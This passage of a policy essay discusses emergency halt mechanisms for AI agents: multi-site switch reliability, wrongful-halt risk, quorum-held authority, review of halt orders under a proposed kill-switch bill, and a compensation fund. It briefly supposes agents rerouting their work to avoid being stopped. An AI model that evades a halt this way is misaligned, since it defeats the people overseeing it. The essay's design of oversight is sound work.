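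Suppose four companies control four sites, and each has a 90% chance of acting within ten minutes. If any one of them can stop the agents, the halt will fail in one out of 10,000 emergencies, but if all four must act, it will fail in 34% of them. Having several switches therefore makes a halt much more reliable when each switch can stop the agents alone, but an agent that can reroute its work may have to be stopped at every site.

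More switches could also mean more wrongful halts. If each company could act on its own and had a 5% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful halt per year would be 19%. Perez's plan reduces this risk by separating the ability to halt agents from the authority to order a halt. But it would give an agency emergency power over the companies that run the infrastructure, and someone could capture that agency. A quorum could control the agency's orders, so plural interruptibility is compatible with a shared root.

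Others object to any root authority, however many people share it. Once one exists, a government needs to pressure only a few known people to stop a whole industry, and it can call almost anything an emergency. The June episode strengthens this objection because one department halted two models without publishing its evidence, and a root key could have extended that decision to every company's agents.

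The reply is that the government managed this without a root key. Without a formal halt power, officials are left to improvise with laws written for other purposes, which may contain fewer safeguards. A halt law could include the four limits that Elem and Talmon say constitutions place on emergency powers: officials may use these powers only as a last resort, only as the law states, only in proportion to the threat and only to end it.

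That reply works only if the new law replaces the old routes. Otherwise, an official who can't assemble a quorum could issue another export order. The 300 firms can't bind a government in this way, but they can limit the office's power. The office should be able to stop only their purchasing agents, and each firm should stay free to leave the network and run its agents under its own control.

### Reviewing a halt and paying for a wrongful one

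Courts are too slow to correct a one-hour pause, so the expiry time has to provide the first protection. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary who ordered a halt would also be the first to review it. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no date on which a halt must end.

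The joint office could do better by agreeing in a contract to be reviewed by a panel of people who hold no shares. The panel could examine the evidence within a day of any halt that lasts longer than an hour, and order the office to release agents that the evidence doesn't implicate. The agents would need to accept the panel's signature for these releases. An attacker could try to capture the panel, so its key should release only named agents, never the whole network.

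Compensation is harder because the bill has no provision for paying a company after a wrongful halt. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that no existing system reliably assigns liability when agents act across several organisations. Holders who had to pay personally would hesitate to sign, and few people would volunteer. The firms could instead protect holders who act in good faith and record their reasons, and pay losses from a shared fund. If the office expected one wrongful halt every two years, each costing $1 million, every firm would need to contribute about $1,700 a year.

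The fund would also have to cover missed halts, because an office that paid only for wrongful halts would save money by waiting whenever the evidence was unclear. Missed halts could cost far more than wrongful ones, so the firms would probably need insurance and a limit on each claim. They would also need to exclude bribed holders from the protection, which requires knowing who signed and, after a missed halt, who refused.
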